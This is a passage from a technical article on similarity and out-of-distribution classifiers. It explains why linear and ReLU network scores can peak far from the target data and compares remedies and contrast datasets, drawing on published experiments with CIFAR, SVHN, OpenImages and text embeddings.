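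A logistic regression could represent the hill if it also took the squares and pairwise products of the embedding's numbers as inputs. For an embedding of 384 numbers, that adds 73,920 inputs, and the user would have to estimate their weights from the same data. A neural network's logit can also curve near the data, but if the network uses ReLU units, a common type, the logit straightens out again far away.

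### Embeddings scaled to unit length

Many systems scale every embedding to length 1, which places all embeddings on a sphere and keeps the logit between b − ‖w‖ and b + ‖w‖. Scores can no longer grow without limit, but the highest score still goes to the embedding that points in the same direction as w, and w does not in general point toward the target data.

In two dimensions the sphere is a circle, so an angle θ describes each embedding. Put the target mean at 0° and the contrast mean at 60°. If both datasets have the same round shape, w points in the direction of the target mean minus the contrast mean, which is −60°, on the far side of the target from the contrast. If w has length 10 and the offset is 0, which puts the boundary midway between the means, the logit is 10 · cos(θ + 60°).

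| Angle θ | Logit | Cosine similarity to the target mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0°, the target mean | 5 | 1 |
| 60°, the contrast mean | −5 | 0.5 |
| −60° | 10 | 0.5 |
| −120° | 5 | −0.5 |

Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, is the usual way to compare embeddings of this kind. The top-scoring input, at −60°, is as far from the target mean as the contrast mean is. An input at −120° scores the same as the target mean, even though it is twice as far from the target mean as the contrast mean is. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier accepts half of the circle, from −150° to 30°.

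If the angle between the target and contrast means is α, the highest score lies 90° − α/2 beyond the target mean, on the side away from the contrast mean. When the means are 20° apart, for example, the highest score is 80° beyond the target mean. It falls at the target mean only when the contrast mean is on the opposite side of the circle. Contrast data that closely resemble the target have other advantages, but they move the highest score farther from the target mean.

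The high scores around −60° do harm only if real inputs land there. Embeddings usually cover only part of the sphere, so real inputs may never reach that region. The user can check where the inputs collected so far land, but not where a new kind of input would.

### Open space risk

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) describes the half-space problem in the vocabulary of computer vision. It deals with systems that are trained on a few classes and then given inputs from many others, such as a face recognition system shown strangers. The standard tool was the linear support vector machine (SVM), which places a flat boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between two classes. In the paper's example, an SVM separates dogs from frogs and birds, but also labels a raccoon as a dog. The region it assigns to dogs is a half-space, "which is mostly open space".

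By open space they mean the region far from any known data, where nobody has good grounds for assigning a label. Their open space risk is the share of the accepted volume that is open space:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier accepts an input and 0 elsewhere, O is the open space, and S is a large ball that contains O and the training data. The ball is necessary because a half-space has infinite volume.

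For a linear classifier, they estimate the risk with two balls that have the same centre. The smaller one, of radius r, contains all the training data, and everything between it and the larger one, of radius R, counts as open space. A boundary near the centre cuts both balls roughly in half, so in d dimensions the risk is about

1 − (r/R)^d

If the larger ball has twice the radius of the smaller, the risk is 75% in two dimensions and 99.9% in ten. One of the image descriptions in their experiments had 3,780 dimensions, which makes the risk practically 100%.

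Volume is a crude measure of open space risk, since stray inputs do not spread evenly through space. Scheirer and colleagues call their formula only one theoretical possibility. They minimise the sum of this risk and the error on the training data, because a classifier could eliminate the risk by rejecting everything.

Their method, the 1-vs-set machine, keeps the SVM's boundary and adds a second one parallel to it, on the far side of the target data. The classifier accepts only inputs that fall in the slab between the two. Training has three steps:

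1. Fit an ordinary linear SVM and compute its score for every training example.
2. Place the second plane at the highest score of any target example.
3. Move both planes up or down the sorted list of scores as long as this lowers the combined risk.

The risk in the last step has one term that grows as the slab gets wider than the target data and another that grows as it gets narrower. A final adjustment shifts each plane by an amount the user can set.

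In the example with the logit 8 − 4x₁, the slab might accept logits between 0 and 20, which correspond to values of x₁ between −3 and 2. The classifier now rejects the point (−10, 0) because its logit of 48 is outside that range. The ranking inside the slab does not change, so a user who selects the highest-scoring accepted inputs still gets those at the outer edge first.

Scheirer and colleagues trained classifiers on one collection of photographs, Caltech 256, and took the unfamiliar test images from another, ImageNet. In one setting, each classifier was trained on 70 images of its own class and 14 from each of five others, and had to reject images from 87 classes. The 1-vs-set machine balanced precision and recall better than the ordinary linear SVM in nearly all comparisons. With only three other classes in training, it made 8,129 fewer false acceptances across the tests. On faces, the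 two methods performed about equally when all test faces belonged to the 12 known people, and the gap between them widened as the test included more strangers.

The second plane cannot account for all of these results. Scheirer and colleagues usually got their best results when the first plane also moved closer to the target data, which is much like raising the threshold of an ordinary SVM. Moving the second plane on its own did affect the results, so it contributed something.

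The slab still extends without limit parallel to its two planes. It accepts (0, 100), for example, because that point has the same logit as the target mean. On the circle of unit-length embeddings, accepting only logits between 2 and 8 excludes the highest-scoring points, around −60°, but leaves two arcs of equal size, one around the target mean and one around −120°.

Scheirer and colleagues argue that the slab's share of a ball goes to zero as the ball grows, so its open space risk in the two-ball calculation is zero. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) objects that the slab still takes up infinite space, so the risk remains. Both statements are correct, but the slab's share may not get close to zero until the ball is very large. In two dimensions, a slab 5 units wide takes up about 3% of a ball of radius 100. In 384 dimensions, the slab from −3 to 2 takes up about 37%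 of a ball of the same radius, because most of the ball's volume lies close to any flat surface through its centre.

Scheirer and colleagues describe the machine as only a first step. According to *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), a review of the field, later work defined open space as everything beyond a fixed distance from every training example. By that definition (0, 100) lies in open space, but any slab parallel to the boundary at x₁ = 2 that accepts the target mean also accepts (0, 100). The new definition came with a model called compact abating probability, which lowers the score as an input moves away from the training examples, instead of measuring its distance from a plane.

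## Do neural networks avoid the problem?

A neural network's logit can be nonlinear, so it can follow the ideal log ratio near the training data much more closely than logistic regression can. Far from the data, the logit of the most common kind of network becomes linear, as in logistic regression.

### Why the logit straightens out

Each hidden unit in a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is on and outputs the sum unchanged. Otherwise, it is off and outputs 0. For all inputs that turn on the same units, the network is a chain of weighted sums, which is equivalent to a single weighted sum, so the logit is v·x + a with the same v and a.

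*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) describes how a ReLU network divides its input space into regions with flat sides. Inputs in the same region turn on the same units, so a finite number of units gives a finite number of regions. This is also true of networks with convolutions, skip connections and the usual kinds of pooling.

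Now take an input x and move away from the origin along the ray αx, with α growing. The ray may cross many regions, but it cannot leave one and come back. The regions are convex, so if two points on the ray lie in the same region, everything between them does too. With finitely many regions, there must be a last one that the ray never leaves, and there the logit is exactly linear in α:

z(αx) = α(v·x) + a

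Theorem 3.1 of the paper applies this to a network with one logit for each of K classes. If no two classes have the same weight vector in any region, then for almost every x, the probability of one of the classes tends to 1 as α grows. In the last region, the logit of class k changes by v_k·x for each unit of α. The gap between the logit with the largest slope and each other logit therefore grows without limit, and that class's softmax probability tends to 1. The exceptions are inputs for which two classes tie for the largest slope, and these have zero volume.

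Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak. It can fail, for example, in a region where every unit in the last hidden layer outputs zero, because the logits are constant there.

For a classifier with one target class and one contrast class, the condition is that v is not zero. The score then tends to 1 if v·x is positive and to 0 if it is negative. The theorem doesn't determine the sign. In a region without training examples, the sign depends on the weights' random starting values and on how training adjusted them to fit other inputs.

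*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence of how much chance matters. The researchers trained image classifiers with a background class for contrast data and tested them on noise images multiplied by 10,000. Over five runs, the average FPR95 was 80% for networks trained on photographs of house numbers and 20% for networks trained on CIFAR-10, each with an error bar of 20 points. One would get these figures if the house-number networks accepted all the noise in four runs, the CIFAR-10 networks accepted all of it in one run, and both rejected all of it in their other runs. The results also depended on how the researchers made the distant inputs. Networks trained on handwritten digits rejected all the multiplied noise, but accepted 99.9% of noise images shifted by 10,000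 units in a random direction.

Smoother units such as the GELU, a common alternative to ReLU, don't help either. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measurement in which a GELU network's output diverged on both sides of the data. A single GELU is almost linear for large positive inputs and almost zero for large negative ones, so it grows without limit in only one direction. But a network usually has units that grow in each direction, so some of them are in their linear range whichever way the input moves.

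### One dimension and hundreds

Suppose the target data lie around 0 on a single axis and the contrast data around 3. A network with two hidden units could separate them with the logit

z(x) = ReLU(2 − x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1)

Everything to the left of 1 belongs to one region, where the logit is 2 − x. It therefore keeps rising as x moves left, past the target data and away from the contrast data. If there are contrast data around −3 as well, the network could instead learn

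z(x) = 3 − 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(−x)

which is 3 minus twice the distance from 0.

| x | Logit and score, contrast data on one side | Logit and score, contrast data on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 12 (over 0.9999) | −17 (under 0.0001) |
| −3 | 5 (0.99) | −3 (0.05) |
| 0 | 2 (0.88) | 3 (0.95) |
| 3 | −4 (0.02) | −3 (0.05) |

The second network behaves as the owner of the archive would want, because an axis has only two ends and the contrast data cover both. But a unit that switches on only beyond the last contrast example could make the logit rise again, because it is off for all the training data and the loss therefore provides no gradient to correct its weights.

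Surrounding the target data gets harder with every dimension. Two points enclose an interval on a line, but enclosing part of a plane takes at least three lines. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018) state in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* that enclosing a point in d dimensions takes at least d + 1 flat surfaces. An embedding of 384 numbers therefore needs at least 385 surfaces, and even those would enclose the data only loosely. If they were evenly arranged around the target mean at a distance of 1, the corners of the enclosed region would be 384 units from the mean.

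Contrast data also have to determine where each surface lies. If a million contrast examples were spread evenly in all directions around the target mean in 384 dimensions, the nearest one to a randomly chosen direction would typically be about 75° away, not far from a right angle. Real contrast data, such as street scenes, cover far fewer directions.

The main theorem of Beise and colleagues applies to networks in which no layer is wider than the input. In such a network, every connected piece of the region assigned to a class extends to infinity. This holds for ReLU units and for any continuous, strictly increasing or decreasing unit, such as the sigmoid. A network that takes embeddings of 384 numbers and has 256 units in each hidden layer therefore cannot enclose the animal archive, whatever contrast data the owner collects. Both networks in the table have two units for one input, which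 is just wide enough to enclose a region, but a network with enough width still has to learn an enclosed region from the contrast data.

### Inputs that cannot go far

These results describe inputs whose distance from the training data grows without limit, but many real inputs can't move that far. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and embeddings scaled to unit length lie on a sphere. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not apply directly to images.

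They also tested whether the problem appears within the pixel range. For each of 10,000 images of uniform noise, they looked for the smallest scaling factor that made an ordinary classifier 99.9% confident in some class. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. They then clipped the scaled pixel values to the permitted range. Depending on the training set, 98.7% to 99.9% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence. At a factor of 8.1, this procedure sets about 88% of the values in a noise image to the maximum, producing a mostly white image with coloured specks that a CIFAR-10 classifier confidently assigns to a class such as bird or truck.

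A direct search for high-confidence inputs found failures even closer to the training data. On blurred noise, the CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 82%, and its confidence separated real test images from the noise with an AUROC of 83%. Changing each pixel value by up to 0.3, in whatever way raised confidence most, increased the average to 100% and lowered the AUROC to 4%. These networks were trained without contrast data, so the results measure confidence in a class rather than similarity, but they show that networks can give high outputs on meaningless inputs even in a bounded space.

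Layer normalisation, a standard part of many modern networks, also limits how extreme a score can be. It rescales the numbers in a layer to a fixed mean and spread, separately for each input. Rashid and colleagues point out that this keeps the logits bounded. Batch normalisation does not, because after training it rescales by statistics from the training data, so an extreme input can still produce an extreme logit. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove a stronger result for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on a squared-error loss: one layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps its average output within a finite limit for all inputs. In their experiments on one-dimensional problems, ordinary finite networks continued the local trend beyond the data, while those with layer normalisation soon levelled off.

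However, a logit that levels off without falling can still rank distant points above the target data. If the logit in the one-sided example flattened out at 5 to the left of the data, the point −10 would still score higher than the target data around 0.

### Scores that move towards one half

Some models have guarantees about their outputs far from the training data. Most come from research on confidence, where an unfamiliar input should get equal probability for every class, or 0.5 each when there are two.

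A radial basis function (RBF) network reaches this limit. It replaces the weighted sums with bumps centred on the N training examples x₁, …, x_N, and the logit of class k is

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Every bump fades with distance, so all the logits tend to 0. Theorem 3.2 of Hein and colleagues says how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let A be the largest such total. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K if

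r² ≥ (1/γ) · log( A / log(1 + Kε) )

With two classes, A = 10, γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the radius is 2.5. Raising A to 1,000 increases it only to 3.3, so large weights do little harm. The width of the bumps matters more. If embeddings have 384 independent numbers, each with variance 1, two typical target examples lie about 28 units apart. With γ = 1, almost every new animal photograph would then count as unfamiliar. A more sensible γ of 1/768 gives a radius of 69.

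A user has to store the training examples and measure the distance to each of them for every new input. Hein and colleagues ran their image experiments only on convolutional networks, so they did not test whether this guarantee improves results. They call finding a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem. A limit of 0.5 is too high for the owner of the archive, but adding a fixed offset of −3 to the logit would lower it to 0.05.

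Bayesian methods start from the observation that many different weights fit the training data about equally well. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, apply this idea to the last layer alone. They replace its trained weights μ with a bell-shaped distribution around μ, whose covariance Σ is larger where the training data say less about the weights. Averaging the prediction over this distribution gives approximately σ(z), with

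z = μ·φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

where φ is the embedding that the rest of the network produces. Far along a ray, the numerator and the denominator both grow in proportion to distance, so z tends to a constant. The paper proves that confidence then stays below a ceiling that is itself less than 1. The method works on a network that someone has already trained.

It guarantees less than a user of similarity scores might hope. In the one-sided example above, suppose each of the two output weights has a standard deviation of 0.5. The score at the target centre falls from 0.88 to 0.84, and the score at −10 falls from over 0.9999 to 0.96. The distant point still ranks first, and moving x further left still raises its score, which approaches 0.96 from below. The sign of z doesn't change, which Kristiadi and colleagues count as an advantage because accuracy stays the same, but this also means that a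 threshold of 0.5 accepts exactly the same inputs as before.

Different directions can still change places in the ranking, since Σ is larger for embeddings unlike those in training. This may be why the method did well in many tests. Kristiadi and colleagues trained two-class networks on pairs of easily confused classes and tested them on noise multiplied by 100. The AUROC of the confidence rose from 11% to 99.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 1.5% to 94% for CIFAR-100. The method failed on a ten-class network for handwritten digits, which remained 99.9% confident on average on noise multiplied by 2,000, with an AUROC of 10%. Applying the method to every layer raised that AUROC to 97%, but this version took 151 seconds to process the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 1.7 seconds for the last-layer version and 1.2 for the plain network.

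A follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), removes the ceiling's dependence on the weights. The variance φᵀΣφ grows with the square of the distance, so its square root grows only as fast as the logit. The extension adds a term to the variance that is almost zero near the data and grows with the cube of the distance. The square root of the variance then grows faster than the logit, so every class probability tends to 1/K. Averaged over five OOD test sets, FPR95 fell from 25% to 4% for digits, from 30% to 24% for CIFAR-10 and from 70% to 63% for CIFAR-100. Those gains came from tuning the added term on noise images, which made the probabilities on ordinary test data slightly less accurate. Without such images, the CIFAR-10 figure hardly changed.

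### Scores that fall towards zero

A small change to the last layer can make the score tend to 0 at great distances. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, train a logistic classifier of target images against contrast images, but allow only negative weights in its last layer. Its logit is

g(x) = b − Σ_j c_j h_j(x)

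where every c_j is positive and the h_j are the outputs of the last ReLU units, which are never negative. The logit can't exceed b anywhere, and it falls without limit along any ray on which at least one of those units keeps growing. The researchers found no ray on which this failed. The function 3 − 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(−x) has exactly this form.

On its own, this classifier was weak. With CIFAR-10 as the target data, its AUROC was 73% against house numbers, 63% against CIFAR-100 and 59% against blurred noise. With CIFAR-100 as the target, it scored 30% against blurred noise, so the noise usually ranked above real photographs. The sign constraint may not be the cause, since the network was small and Meinke and colleagues also trained it to resist small deliberate changes to the contrast images. They report no harm from the constraint itself. Their complete system, which combines this classifier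 with a larger one trained by Outlier Exposure, reached 98% against house numbers for CIFAR-10 and kept its accuracy at 95%. The small classifier therefore provides the guarantee about distant inputs, while the larger one provides most of the ability to detect realistic ones.

Rashid and colleagues get a similar guarantee by changing only the background class. An ordinary background class has a logit that is linear in the embedding G(x), like those of the target classes. They square each number in the embedding first and require positive weights:

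z_bg(x) = w·G(x)² + b, with every w_j > 0

A background logit that is quadratic in the embedding eventually exceeds a linear target logit as the embedding grows. In the one-sided example, the embedding at the target centre is (2, 0). With weights of 0.2 and no offset, the target logit there is 2, the background logit is 0.8, and the score is 0.77. The two logits are equal at −3, and beyond that point the background logit is larger. At −10, the embedding is (12, 0), the target logit is 12, and the background logit is 0.2 · 144 = 28.8, so the score is practically 0.

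For ReLU networks, the background class provably gets the highest score far enough along almost every ray. This result requires an embedding that keeps growing, so it does not apply when layer normalisation before the last layer stops the squared term from growing. The table gives FPR95 for networks trained from scratch. For each training set, the realistic inputs are six other sets of images, including noise in the normal pixel range.

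| Training set | Test inputs | No background class | Linear background class | Squared background class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Noise × 10,000 | 99% | 80% | 0% |
| House numbers | Realistic | 24% | 2% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise × 10,000 | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Realistic | 51% | 6% | 6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise × 10,000 | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Realistic | 77% | 28% | 26% |

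Squaring removes the failures at extreme distances and has almost no drawbacks, although on handwritten digits the results for realistic inputs were worse with it (7%) than without it (3%). Almost all of the improvement on realistic inputs comes from having a background class, which requires contrast data (here, 300,000 random images). No change to the last layer helps when the network embeds an odd input among the target data.

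Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, build distance into the probability itself. Their method is for text, which a language model represents as one embedding per token. It keeps the two-class loss but replaces the sigmoid with

s = exp(−d²)

where d measures how far a text lies from a summary of all the target texts. A target example then costs d², and a contrast example costs −log(1 − exp(−d²)). The score is 1 at d = 0, 0.37 at d = 1 and 0.02 at d = 2, and it cannot rise again as d grows.

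To compute d², the method projects the embeddings onto a number of learned directions and adds up the squared differences from the target summary. In each direction, it gives more weight to the tokens that match that direction best. If every token counted equally and there were as many directions as numbers in an embedding, d would have the form of a Mahalanobis distance. But the two-class loss also determines how much each direction counts, and directions that don't separate the two datasets only increase the loss on target examples. In the earlier example, with target data around (0, 0) and contrast data around (4, 0), training with this loss would give the vertical direction almost no weight. Although the score always falls as d grows, d would stay small at (0, 100), and the point would still score close to 1.

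Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on a model that summarises BBC news articles, with general web text as contrast data and other news, Reddit posts and chat dialogues as OOD inputs. The method had a higher AUROC than an ordinary two-class classifier at every amount of contrast data they tried, up to 10,000 examples. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the exponential from that of the token weighting. The token weighting clearly matters, since a version trained without any contrast data had an average FPR95 of 5%, compared with 28% for the best competing method. The method is slower than a Mahalanobis distance, but much faster than running the language model's encoder. Hofmann and colleagues name the choice of contrast data as a main limitation, because those data determine the shape of the boundary.

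## How much does the score depend on the contrast data?

Besides proving what ideal scores estimate, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained real classifiers for one target dataset against several contrast sets. The target was CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. The network was a 40-layer Wide ResNet, a standard image classifier, and it worked directly on pixels. There were five contrast sets:

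- uniform noise, in which every pixel value is random;
- CIFAR-10 photographs with 10% of their pixels changed;
- SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs;
- OpenImages, about nine million varied photographs, shrunk to CIFAR's size;
- 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection of small pictures, whose creators later withdrew it because some were offensive.

Each classifier was then tested on ranking 10,000 new CIFAR-10 photographs above several other kinds of image. The table gives the AUROC in per cent. The means exclude the figures in brackets, which are for new images from the contrast set.

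| Test inputs | Uniform noise | Changed pixels | House numbers | OpenImages, separate | OpenImages, shared | Tiny Images, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | (100) | 100 | 38.6 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Blurred noise | 47.1 | 44.4 | 98.9 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 |
| House numbers | 71.2 | 55.1 | (100) | 96.4 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Classrooms | 34.7 | 66.1 | 37.3 | 100 | 100 | 99.6 |
| Faces | 35.1 | 48.5 | 65.1 | 95.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
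| CIFAR-100 | 47.3 | 47.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 68.3 | 94.8 |
| OpenImages | 44.7 | 57.2 | 48.6 | (100) | (100) | 91.4 |
| Tiny Images | 41.2 | 52.2 | 65.7 | 72.4 | 80.8 | (98.8) |
| Mean | 45.9 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 89.0 | 92.5 | 97.9 |

The runs differ in more than the contrast set. In "shared" training, one network learns both to tell target from contrast data and to sort the target photographs into their ten categories, using the same layers for both tasks except the last. The house-number classifier used shared training too, while the noise and changed-pixel classifiers learned only to tell the two datasets apart. The OpenImages runs used AutoAugment, which distorts the training images in varied ways, and the Tiny Images runs did not.

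These differences are too small to explain the whole range. With OpenImages, shared training raises the mean by 3.5 points. AutoAugment may account for a few more. On blurred noise, classrooms, faces and CIFAR-100, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence is 90% with it and 84% without it. Across contrast sets, the mean ranges from 46% to 98%. The means also cover slightly different test sets, but no classifier had any of those four sets as contrast data, and on them the range is even wider, from 41% to 99%.

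Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated only the OpenImages runs. Over five repeats of the shared version, the mean AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The other columns come from single runs, and their figures may be less stable.

### Contrast data that are too easy

The classifier trained against uniform noise separates photographs from noise perfectly. On the other test sets, its AUROC ranges from 34.7% to 71.2% and averages 45.9%, slightly worse than guessing. Its loss fell almost to zero within the first few epochs (passes through the training data), leaving it almost nothing more to learn. A single simple feature is enough to tell photographs from uniform noise, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours only in photographs.

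The score doesn't seem to measure smoothness, since blurred noise is very smooth but ranks about level with the photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the differences between test sets to random fluctuation. If they are right, another training run might have given a figure above 50% for classrooms instead of 34.7%, and the 34.7% doesn't mean the network found something animal-like or truck-like in them.

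House numbers are also too easy as contrast data, even though they are real photographs. The classifier trained against them reaches an AUROC of 100% on new house numbers but 37.3% on classrooms. On uniform noise it gets 38.6%, so in about six pairs out of ten, a noise image scores as more similar to CIFAR-10 than a CIFAR-10 photograph does. A threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs also accepts every noise image. Both results would follow if all the noise images got nearly the same score, higher than about 61% of the photographs.

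A network can solve this task by learning to recognise house numbers and giving everything else a high score. Classrooms and noise contain no digits, so nothing lowers their scores. Bitterwolf and colleagues similarly suggest that the classifier does not generalise to images without features like those in SVHN. The 98.9% on blurred noise fits this explanation, since many house-number pictures are blurry patches of colour.

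With 300 classroom images, the sampling error of an AUROC is at most about 3 points, so 37.3% is clearly below chance for this network. The AUROC on classrooms is also below chance with CIFAR-100 as the target, at 34.8%. The results on noise are less consistent. The same method gets 53.2% with CIFAR-100 as the target, while a classifier with a background class for the house numbers gets 24.5%.

That second method shows how much house numbers leave undecided. A background class has the same ideal ranking as a two-class discriminator, yet with CIFAR-10 as the target and house numbers as contrast data, the two networks behave very differently:

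| Test inputs | Discriminator, shared training | Background class |
|---|---|---|
| Classrooms | 37.3% | 89.4% |
| Uniform noise | 38.6% | 58.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.2% | 85.4% |
| Mean of seven sets | 58.5% | 83.6% |

Neither mean beats an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which uses no contrast data and whose confidence averages 85% on the same seven sets. A user who had only house numbers as contrast data would have done better without the discriminator.

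### Broad collections of photographs

OpenImages covers far more subjects, and the classifier trained against it performs well on every clearly different test set. The table compares the FPR95 of the separately trained discriminator with that of an ordinary classifier's confidence.

| Test inputs | Ordinary classifier | Discriminator trained on OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| OpenImages | 63.7% | 0.0% |
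| House numbers | 47.9% | 6.2% |
| Faces | 76.0% | 8.7% |
| Tiny Images | 53.4% | 65.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 83.8% |

In these tests, the discriminator fails on images near the target data rather than far from it. When the target is CIFAR-10, it rejects every new OpenImages photograph but accepts 83.8% of CIFAR-100 images, which have the same format but different categories. When the target is CIFAR-100, it accepts 96.5% of CIFAR-10 images, and its AUROC is 50.1%, no better than guessing.

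Class labels can partly make up for poor contrast data. Bitterwolf and colleagues' combined score s₂ multiplies the discriminator's score by the highest class probability. Using it raised the mean AUROC of the shared networks from 58.5% to 90.2% with house numbers as contrast data, from 92.5% to 97.3% with OpenImages, and from 97.9% to 98.0% with Tiny Images. The gain was larger when the contrast data was worse. On CIFAR-100, though, the combined score with OpenImages still had an FPR95 of 58.8%, about the same as the ordinary classifier alone.

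One of their experiments resembles the owner's archive of animals. The target was nine groups of animals from ImageNet, and the contrast data were ImageNet's remaining categories. With shared training, the discriminator's FPR95 was 10.1% on flowers, 0.2% on aircraft and below 0.1% on cars, compared with 60.1%, 50.2% and 73.2% for an ordinary animal classifier. The discriminator's results are very good, but ImageNet has categories for daisies, airliners and sports cars. The contrast data therefore already included pictures similar to the test images, and an X-ray would have been a harder test.

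The weight of the contrast data in the training loss seems to matter much less than the choice of data. When Bitterwolf and colleagues varied this weight from 0.1 to 2 for CIFAR-10 with OpenImages, the mean AUROC of a score that also used class labels stayed between 97.1% and 97.3%. With CIFAR-100 as the target, low weights sometimes did serious harm. FPR95 on uniform noise was 93% at a weight of 0.1, 10% at 0.25, 45% at 0.5 and zero at 1 and 2. The rise between 0.25 and 0.5 suggests that chance also played a part.

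### When image processing becomes the signal

Two datasets can differ in ways unrelated to what the pictures show. For example, large photographs have to be shrunk to fit CIFAR's format, and programs can use different rules, called interpolation methods, to compute the smaller image. If a row of six pixels crosses a sharp edge, with brightness 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100, a program that keeps the first pixel of each pair returns 0, 0, 100, while one that averages each pair returns 0, 50, 100. The choice of method therefore leaves small differences at edges throughout the dataset.

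Bitterwolf and colleagues report that when the target and contrast images have been resized with different methods, the discriminator reaches 100% training accuracy with almost no loss, but what it has learned does not carry over to other test sets. It can separate the two sets using only the traces that resizing leaves in the images. If the archive's owner had shrunk the animal photographs with one program and the street scenes with another, a crossroads shrunk with the first program could score as an animal. The classifier would still look perfect on held-out images, because they carry the same traces.

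They consider OpenImages a suitable replacement for Tiny Images, but the results leave some doubt about what the discriminator learned from it. OpenImages contains many photographs of cats, cars and ships, which are also CIFAR-10 categories. A classifier that relied on subject alone would confuse some of them with the target, yet the AUROC on new OpenImages photographs is 99.99%, so the discriminator must be using something besides subject. It may be framing, since a CIFAR picture usually shows one object that fills the frame, or some remaining trace of how the files were made. Either would help explain the failure on CIFAR-100, which shares both with CIFAR-10.

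Tiny Images avoids this problem because the makers of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 took their photographs from it. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the CIFAR pictures before training, but the remaining ones still had the same origin and format as the target data. The network therefore had fewer incidental differences to use and had to rely more on content. Few users will find contrast data that match their target data so closely.

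CIFAR-100 is also an easier test than it looks, because the contrast data come from the same collection as the test images. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) warns that such overlap lets a model learn the characteristics of a test source, which inflates AUROC and makes studies hard to compare. Its benchmark therefore takes contrast and test data from different groups of datasets.

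Overlap can't explain all of the advantage of Tiny Images. On OpenImages, which has a separate origin, the classifier's FPR95 is 25.6%, almost the same as its 24.7% on CIFAR-100. An ordinary classifier's FPR95 on OpenImages is 66.4%. So the 97.9% average reflects a much better detector, though the same method would probably produce a worse one for most other targets.

### Swapping the target and the contrast data

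In *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020) trained a two-class VGG-16 network (an older standard design) with 50,000 CIFAR-10 images as the target and 50,000 CIFAR-100 images as the contrast set. They then swapped the datasets' roles. The AUROC figures are averages over three runs.

| Test inputs | Target CIFAR-10, contrast CIFAR-100 | Target CIFAR-100, contrast CIFAR-10 |
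|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 kinds of object | 99.0% | 84.8% |
| STL-10, ten kinds of object | 93.7% | 90.7% |
| LSUN, indoor and outdoor scenes | 98.9% | 91.2% |
| Places365, scenery | 98.8% | 88.2% |
| Textures | 99.7% | 65.4% |

Swapping the training data and the contrast data only reverses the labels, so an image's scores before and after the swap should add up to about 1. If a picture of tree bark gets 0.1 as a CIFAR-10 image, it should get about 0.9 as a CIFAR-100 image, even though it belongs to neither dataset. Nandy and colleagues make this argument against using such a classifier as a detector.

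Both AUROC figures can still be high if the new images fall between the two datasets. Most scenes do, scoring lower than CIFAR-10 and higher than CIFAR-100 on the first classifier's scale. Textures lie much closer to CIFAR-100, perhaps because its hundred categories include more varied surfaces. The first classifier's 99.7% therefore reflects the textures' resemblance to CIFAR-100 more than any general ability to detect unusual images.

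The STL-10 row has a different problem, because most of its pictures belong with the target data by subject. Nine of STL-10's ten categories, such as ships and horses, are also CIFAR-10 categories, yet the first classifier ranks STL-10 pictures below CIFAR-10 pictures in 93.7% of pairs. The network must be responding to some other difference between the collections, which may be the effect of resizing, since STL-10 pictures start out larger. The benchmark counts this ranking as a success, but it would be wrong for a user who wanted more photographs of ships and horses.

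### Contrast data for text embeddings

Similar comparisons exist for text classifiers that use ready-made embeddings, though they measure something else. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) select web pages for training language models. A multilingual network turns each document into 768 numbers, and a small classifier with one hidden layer separates curated text, such as exam questions and instructions with answers, from ordinary web pages.

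They compared two kinds of contrast data. One was a random sample of web pages, which includes advertisements, menus and spam. The other consisted of pages that a first classifier scored between the 50th and 75th percentiles, which tend to be fluent but uninformative. For each kind, they kept the 10% of pages that the resulting classifier scored highest and trained a billion-parameter language model on them.

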